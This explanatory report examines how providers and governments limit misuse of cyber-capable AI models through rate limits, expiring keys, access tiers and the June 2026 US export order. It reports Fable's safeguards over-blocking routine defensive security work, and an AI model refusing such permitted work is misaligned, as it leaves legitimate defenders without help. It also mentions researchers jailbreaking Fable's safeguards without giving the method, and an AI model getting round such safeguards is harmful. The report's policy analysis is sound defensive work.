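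The maximum number of requests a thief can make with a stolen credential is its rate limit multiplied by the time it stays valid. If an API key allows 1,000 requests an hour and is valid for 90 days, a thief who copies it on the first day can make at most 2,160,000 requests. If the key is valid for seven days, the maximum falls to 168,000. Also halving the rate limit to 500 requests an hour lowers the maximum to 84,000, about 4% of the original figure.

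Most of that reduction came from shortening the key's life, which also inconveniences the owner less than lowering the rate limit. Lowering the rate alone would require a limit of 78 requests an hour to cut the total from 2,160,000 requests to 168,000, and the key would be nearly useless to anyone running several agents. Replacing a key every week is a nuisance, but software can do it automatically.

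A thief can usually use a stolen key for less than its full lifetime, because part of that time has passed before the theft. If theft is equally likely on any day, the 90-day key has an average of 45 days left and the seven-day key has three and a half. The owner may also notice the theft and cancel the key sooner. But if the thief still has access to where the owner stores keys, they can copy each replacement until somebody finds the intrusion.

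The calculation also counts only requests and doesn't measure harm. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a seven-day expiry would have shortened that by at least two weeks if they couldn't get the next key. But many attackers need far less than seven days to break in.

### The measures in use

Each measure addresses a different failure, and each has a fairly obvious way around it.

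| Measure | Failure it addresses | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Usage or spending cap | Misuse that needs a lot of requests | Someone with many accounts |
| Seven-day expiry of keys | A copied key that nobody has missed | A thief who can copy the next key |
| Credentials that last minutes | A permanent key left in a file or in program code | An intruder on a machine that can request new ones |
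| Hardware security key | A stolen or guessed password | Someone who takes over an open session |
| List of approved network addresses | A working key used from elsewhere | An intruder inside the owner's network |

Rate limits and short-lived credentials do not stop a verified member from misusing their own account, though rate limits restrict how much they can do with it.

On Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans, customers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on the Mythos and Fable models combined. After that, they can buy more with credits. On the cheaper Pro plan, Mythos is available only with credits. Anthropic doesn't describe these limits as a security measure, and they probably exist mainly to ration computing power. A cap that customers can pay to exceed does little against an attacker with money or a stolen payment card. A spending limit that the account owner sets is more useful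 against theft, because a thief can't raise it without access to the account settings.

Anthropic also enforces its limits on the number of people in the higher tiers. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses the special access in every assigned workspace until it is back under the limit. This reduces the number of people whose credentials are worth stealing.

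**Expiring keys.** The owner of an ordinary Claude API key can choose a preset lifetime from three hours to 30 days, a custom lifetime, or no expiry, though an organisation can set a maximum for its staff. Under the stricter rules of the Cyber Verification Program, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it won't allow API keys at all.

Anthropic asks applicants for the two higher tiers to attest that they replace keys at least every seven days, but its setup instructions say that API keys must be turned off. The stricter rule seems to apply in practice, because a workspace that doesn't meet the requirements doesn't get the access.

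*Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement Anthropic recommends for permanent keys. The customer's own identity system, often run by its cloud provider, issues a signed statement identifying the program that is requesting access. Anthropic checks the statement against rules the customer has set and returns a credential that expires in minutes. In the invented example, a credential valid for ten minutes would allow a thief about 167 requests. Developers also have no permanent key to leave in a file by mistake. An intruder who controls the machine can keep requesting new credentials, but only while they remain on it, which gives the owner's security team more chances to notice them.

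**Hardware keys.** The hardware key that OpenAI requires of individual Daybreak members is a small device that proves the owner's identity at each login.

OpenAI accepts only devices whose secret can't be copied, synced or backed up, and it verifies the device's model during registration. It doesn't accept a similar credential stored on a phone or in a password manager, since someone who broke into its storage might be able to copy it. A member who removes the key can lose access to Daybreak and has to repeat the identity check to get it back.

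The 1 October deadline for existing members, now past, was not the first date announced. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published in April, said individuals using the most permissive models would need the stricter sign-in from 1 June. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* later gave 1 September as the date for hardware-backed keys.

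A hardware key protects the login, but malicious software on the member's computer might still steal a session that is already open. OpenAI therefore makes sessions shorter, which reduces exposure just as an expiring API key does. It also alerts members to new logins. Anyone trying to take over an account with a stolen recovery key has to wait 48 hours, and the real owner may notice in that time.

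**Network addresses.** If a key works only from listed addresses, a thief can't use it from anywhere else. For GPT‑6 Cyber, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that API access requires a list of permitted addresses "by default", which suggests that OpenAI can make exceptions. The restriction suits a company whose security tools run on a few fixed servers. It would be awkward for a tester who works from clients' offices, and OpenAI doesn't list it as a requirement for individual members.

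### Where a cap does little

Agents doing legitimate work use a lot of computing. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports on AISI's comparison of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, which measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a human expert a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A company that gives an agent a week of programming may therefore use far more tokens than a criminal who breaks into one neglected server, and a cap low enough to stop the criminal would stop the company first.

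Serious attacks can be cheap. A daily spending limit of $100 would have allowed both RAND's full set of practice challenges and Kimi K3.1 Pro's simulated network attack.

Rate limits slow the model's work on an attack, but some of the most harmful steps hardly use the model. A single command can copy a database with a million records. An agent can also write an attack program once, and the attacker can then run it from their own machine against thousands of targets without sending the provider another request. The French-speaking operator whom Talos studied had built something like this.

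Each account has its own allowance, so the exposure calculation has to multiply the rate and the time by the number of credentials. An attacker can make up for a halved rate by doubling the number of accounts. Someone with 3,500 accounts, as the largest copying campaign had at its peak, could make 3.5 million requests an hour under the limit in the invented example. A cap therefore works only as well as the checks that keep people from opening more accounts. It should work better in the trusted-access tiers, where a second approved identity is hard to get, than on ordinary accounts.

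Providers can avoid some of these problems by limiting only suspicious activity. OpenAI says its safeguards may slow a request instead of blocking it, and may temporarily limit a user's access. An honest user flagged by mistake then loses some time but keeps the account. But this approach gives up the main advantage of a plain cap, because the provider again has to recognise the attacker.

### Giving monitoring time to act

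A rate limit is more useful when someone is monitoring for misuse, because it gives them more time to stop an attack. Suppose an attack needs 30,000 requests. At 10,000 requests an hour, or about three a second, it takes three hours. With a cap of 1,000 an hour, it takes 30. If a reviewer detects and bans the account after 12 hours, the faster attack has already finished, while the slower one is only 40% complete.

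The slower attacker may already have broken into something by then, so the first victim might gain nothing. The benefit goes mainly to later victims. Without monitoring or an expiry date, the attacker could wait the 30 hours.

A cap can also help the owner discover a theft. If a shop's customer-service assistant normally makes 200 requests an hour and the owner sets a limit of 300, a thief who runs several agents on the shop's key will soon hit it. The assistant stops answering, and somebody at the shop looks into why. A limit of 10,000 would give no such warning. Owners who know their normal usage can therefore set more useful limits than a provider that must choose one limit for everybody.

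One disadvantage is that caps may push attackers to spread their work across more accounts, which makes the pattern harder to see.

### What experiments have measured

Researchers have tested how agents perform with different budgets, though usually to measure the models' capabilities. A budget is a reasonable stand-in for the exposure calculation, because a rate limit multiplied by a credential's lifetime gives a fixed total.

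AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, at different token budgets on two simulated attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so taking away 90% of an attacker's tokens would reduce performance by at most about 37%. Each tenfold increase improved performance by roughly the same amount, so halving a budget should reduce performance only about 30% as much as cutting it to a tenth.

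Newer models can make up for losses of this size. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the corporate network attack, while Opus 4.6, released about 18 months later, completed 9.8. A provider that kept the same limit over that period would have allowed much more capable attacks by the end.

Limits matter more for the hardest tasks. In tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that newer models kept improving with larger budgets, while older ones gained less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's own tasks only when given a larger budget. A tight cap might stop an attacker from completing those tasks, but not most of the others.

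*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) provides some of the best evidence in favour of caps. It compared the costs of offensive challenges and defensive investigations, in which an agent searches security records to work out what an intruder did. Success in the offensive challenges rose steadily with spending. In the investigations, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. A spending limit might therefore hinder attackers more than people responding to incidents. It would also hinder penetration testers, who are defenders but do offensive work.

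*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that an attacker could improve an agent's results on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% with less than $36 of computing. Even basic refinement of the agent's instructions could work better than running the same agent repeatedly. An attacker under a strict usage cap therefore has a strong reason to make such improvements.

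There is less evidence on limiting an agent's tools. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) found that agents often failed because they lacked a piece of software and couldn't install it. But *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which interactive tools added only 2.1%, while worked examples added 6.2%. The agents in these experiments were much weaker than current ones. A provider also has little control over tools, since users can install their own on their own machines.

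Other studies set limits without testing their effect. To compare agents fairly, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gave them two hours and either 150 or 500 steps, depending on the task. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) states that it did not isolate the effect of a budget.

None of these experiments tested an hourly limit or an expiring key, and none had a security team trying to catch the agent. The case for these controls therefore rests mostly on reasoning. One can calculate how many requests a thief loses when a key expires sooner, but nobody has published a figure for how many break-ins that prevents. A more direct test would run the same agent against the same monitored network under several hourly limits and record how far it got each time before defenders shut it out.

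## What restriction costs defenders, and who decides

Expiring keys and usage caps are mostly an inconvenience for honest customers. Access tiers can harm them more, because a defender in the wrong tier may not get the best tools. Providers have made most of these decisions, but governments now take part. For nearly three weeks in June 2026, an order from the US government left almost nobody with access to Anthropic's newest models.

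### The case for favouring defenders

Supporters of differential access, the policy of giving defenders better access than everyone else, argue that restrictions mostly bind people who obey them. A hostile intelligence service might steal a model, build its own or use an open-weight one, so a provider that withholds a model from everybody may leave defenders facing attackers who have something similar. Supporters therefore want the provider to keep attackers out and also to pick defenders who can use the model well and help them get it.

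How much to restrict access depends on what the model can do. For modest abilities, supporters recommend promoting access through open release, early access or subsidies. For riskier ones, they recommend managing access with identity checks and tiers. They would deny access by default only in extreme cases, such as a system that gave a small criminal gang the abilities of a state. Even then, they think a few chosen defenders should benefit. For example, the owner could run the model to test other organisations' systems and give them the results without giving them access to the model.

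Which defenders get access depends on how securely an organisation can handle the model and how much an attack on it would harm others. These criteria can conflict. A water company may serve a whole city but have almost no security staff, so it is important to protect but easy to steal access from. Supporters of restricting access therefore tend to favour software makers, cloud companies and security firms, whose work protects other people. A hospital that fixes its own website protects only itself, while a fix Mozilla makes to Firefox can reach over 200 million users.

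The model also has to suit the defender's job. One that finds unknown flaws is more useful to a software developer than to a power company's incident-response team. The list of approved defenders should grow as they fix the flaws the model can find, but that condition is hard to meet because many of the flaws reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November.

### Defenders left waiting

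Anthropic's Project Glasswing put much of this into practice. Axios reported in June that many organisations outside the project had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies had a commercial reason to lobby, because a firm that a provider admits may build products that an excluded rival can't match.

Providers have commercial interests too. Axios notes that selective access lets OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which were considering going public at the time, earn money from their strongest models while keeping them from attackers. This doesn't mean that they sell access to the highest bidder, and a contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval for Daybreak. But outsiders can't check how a provider weighs a valuable customer against a more important defender.

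Independent researchers are limited to the lower access tiers, however skilled they are. Supporters of differential access concede that tight restrictions shut out these researchers and small security start-ups, and can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

Small organisations such as rural hospitals were never likely to qualify for Glasswing, because an attack on one of them would affect too few people. President Trump's 2 June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Access may not help a hospital much if it has nobody to install updates. A security firm that looks after 200 hospitals could probably make better use of the models,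 but it would need separate approval to use them for clients.

Defenders without higher-tier access are also subject to the safety margin on public models, where most blocks can be mistakes because attacks are rare. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to the weaker Opus model. Security professionals then complained publicly that Fable was blocking routine defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

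The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited about five months to test Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Glasswing. Some of the delay was on the European side, since Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree on secure arrangements for using the model. Less than two weeks after the Bloomberg Government report, the US government barred foreigners from using the newest version. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, when Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

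### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Within three days, the US government had learned of the Amazon researchers' report that they had got Fable to find software flaws despite its safeguards.

The report convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were coming soon, according to CyberScoop. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that the order's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. But the law firm Mayer Brown's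 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. A second law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they now needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

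Even a perfect nationality check would have been a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. Suppose a million people use a model, 600,000 of them foreign, and one person in 1,000 in each group is an attacker. Barring foreigners removes 600 attackers and 599,400 honest users, and leaves 400 attackers with access. The ban is easier to justify if, as the government feared, the foreign attackers include spies who would do far more damage than the others. But spies are also among the people most able to get hold of an American's account.

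David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release (quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*). Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and found that weaker models could reproduce the researchers' results. These included Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, so a Chinese intelligence service would not have needed an American model for this work.

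Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its models back on sale. But CyberScoop also found the order odd on this point, because existing models could already scan code and explain how to exploit the flaws they found.

The finding shows only that this one technique gave attackers nothing new. Officials reading the report that week couldn't have known whether other techniques would be as harmless, and AISI's testers were still improving their own attacks on Fable's safeguards when the model went on sale. That uncertainty was a reason to act quickly. But the useful test was to give other models the same task, and that didn't require barring foreigners from both models until the end of the month.

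On 26 June a second letter let trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Techzine noted that Mythos returned at first only for approved American organisations, so foreign Glasswing members still had no access after the legal restriction ended.

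Fable also came back with the new classifier, which blocked the reported technique but flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong and the technique exposed nothing dangerous, the classifier that caused the extra false alarms was needed largely to get the order lifted. Some of the increase in false alarms was temporary, since Fable 5.1, released in September, wrongly blocked defensive coding less often.

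Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking." He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. A company that depends on a model for its defence can plan for a strict rule more easily than for restrictions imposed suddenly by letter.

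### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department applied this idea to people who only send prompts to a model and read its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, because these users never see the model's files, design or source code.

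Commerce had taken a different view in advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on those opinions to treat remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked it.

The government's best reply is probably that repeated access can transfer some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which someone uses the model's answers to train another model. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay responds that people can similarly reconstruct source code from a finished program, though laboriously, yet the rules on giving technology to foreigners in the United States don't cover the program.

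On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never settle that question. The same administration or another could claim the power again.

### The US government's role now

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June sets up a voluntary process for new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, runs a classified test of cyber ability and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

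The length of that period was disputed. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. A longer period gives testers more time to find problems but delays access for the defenders who are next in line. Each week of delay matters because open-weight models are only months behind.

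The text says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement. Ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement anyway, under export law. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," wording that officials do not usually use for a voluntary process. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements. After June, a company that declined to take part would have had good reason to worry.

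Officials completed the detailed framework in August. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, would know the details. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the institute, objected that the public would have no way of knowing about harmful abilities in models governments were already using. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework from the campaign group Protect Democracy.

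Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train their models to score well on it. But the rules for choosing trusted partners contain no exploits, so these reasons don't explain why the public can't see those rules.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does related work under separate agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May and updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. That figure does not measure how often the centre's findings changed a release.

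After the June episode, Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to its most capable models and its safeguards, assign technical staff to work with them, and tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks. Prompt warnings might have helped in June, when the government heard about the problem from outside Anthropic. The government also helps decide who gets Anthropic's Specialized Access by reviewing applicants jointly with the company.

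### Testers outside the United States

Britain's AISI has tested several of the strongest American models, but in September it lost some of its early access. Kelly (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic released the model without first giving it to the institute. Comparable American organisations did get access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was reportedly the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch, and that Anthropic had not explained why.

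Two weeks later, there was evidence that withholding models from the institute was a policy. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their latest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) with the British testers until American authorities had examined them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Without this report, the one model withheld earlier might have looked like an exception, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before that model was withheld.

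The companies had released those three models to customers on 22 September, two days before the Politico report, so British testers could presumably buy ordinary access. But they would lack time to report a weakness before release, and perhaps a version with the safeguards switched off, which they need to measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, sending models only to the American testers means that fewer people look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions because the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. He thought it unserious for Britain to base its AI strategy on AISI beyond the next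 two years.

The British government responded mildly. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic. When eWeek published *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, neither side had disclosed whether British researchers would get Mythos 5.1 later. AISI used Mythos 5 in its December comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it may still have lacked the newer versions, though the comparison doesn't prove this.

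The European Commission has legal powers that Britain's institute lacks. In the spring, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would use its AI Office's enforcement powers, due to begin in August, to secure access to Mythos if necessary (quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A month after that start date, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The talks had begun long before August, so the powers may not be why ENISA got access.

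ENISA and the Commission are also preparing a European blueprint for structured access to advanced models. Techzine reports that it includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. This could shorten the wait for the next model, because the delay over Mythos was partly about where and how Europeans could use it safely.

### Proposals for deciding who gets access

The main proposals differ in who makes the decision and what an applicant who loses can do about it.

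| Approach | Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | The provider | It can adapt within days | The provider sells the access it is rationing |
| Published criteria with appeal | The provider or an agency, under public rules | Applicants can see and challenge the reasons | Attackers can read the rules too |
| Licensing | A government agency | The rules have legal force | Decisions may be slow or political |
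| Rules by capability | A regulator or independent evaluator | Similar models face similar limits | Thresholds go out of date |

Company discretion has worked quickly. Anthropic was accepting applications from individuals within eight months of announcing Mythos Preview, and no legislation was needed. Applicants rejected from its verification programme can reapply after a week, but Anthropic also decides the new application. An appeal would be more meaningful if someone outside the company heard it.

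The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the executive order gives "trusted partners" early access to powerful models without saying what makes a partner trustworthy. It proposes that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it. Under its proposal, federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, would check the NSA's assessments, while cleared agencies would keep the final decision.

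Checking takes time, but the federation considers the work manageable because these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Public criteria would also help an attacker prepare a convincing application. This risk seems acceptable because Anthropic already lists publicly much of the evidence it asks for, and a criminal can't easily produce two certified testers and a client reference.

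Licensing would let a government enforce the rules. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth," and that independent safety testing should be mandatory. Anthropic has also called for strong regulation that applies equally to every leading developer. Its position is partly self-interested, because an equal rule would bind its competitors and might have spared it an order aimed only at its models. A licensing system could still end up like the one in June if officials could change its terms by private letter. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could instead publish the technical features that concern it, so that all developers would know the limit in advance.

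That would be a rule by capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a much broader one. It would sort all AI systems into three tiers according to what they can do, how independently they act, where people use them and how safe they have proved. Each system would go in the highest tier that any of these criteria indicated. Anyone could use a learning model anonymously, while only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and nobody could publish those systems' files. Toh and Jain prefer to have an independent body certify each system, because they consider assignment by developers fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow.

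Their proposal would treat equally dangerous models alike whichever company made them, unlike the June order or company discretion. But it needs a body that most countries would obey, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is already available for download and a regulator in one country can't recall the copies in another.

Others think the greater danger is holding back too much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* warns that too much attention to risk could make the United States miss a rare opportunity to improve its cyber defences. A top US cyber official wants other countries to adopt American open-source models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The small hospitals and lone researchers who wait longest under the tiers could use such models without an application or nationality check. Attackers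 could use them just as freely, so the case for releasing one is strongest when an equally capable model is already free to download.
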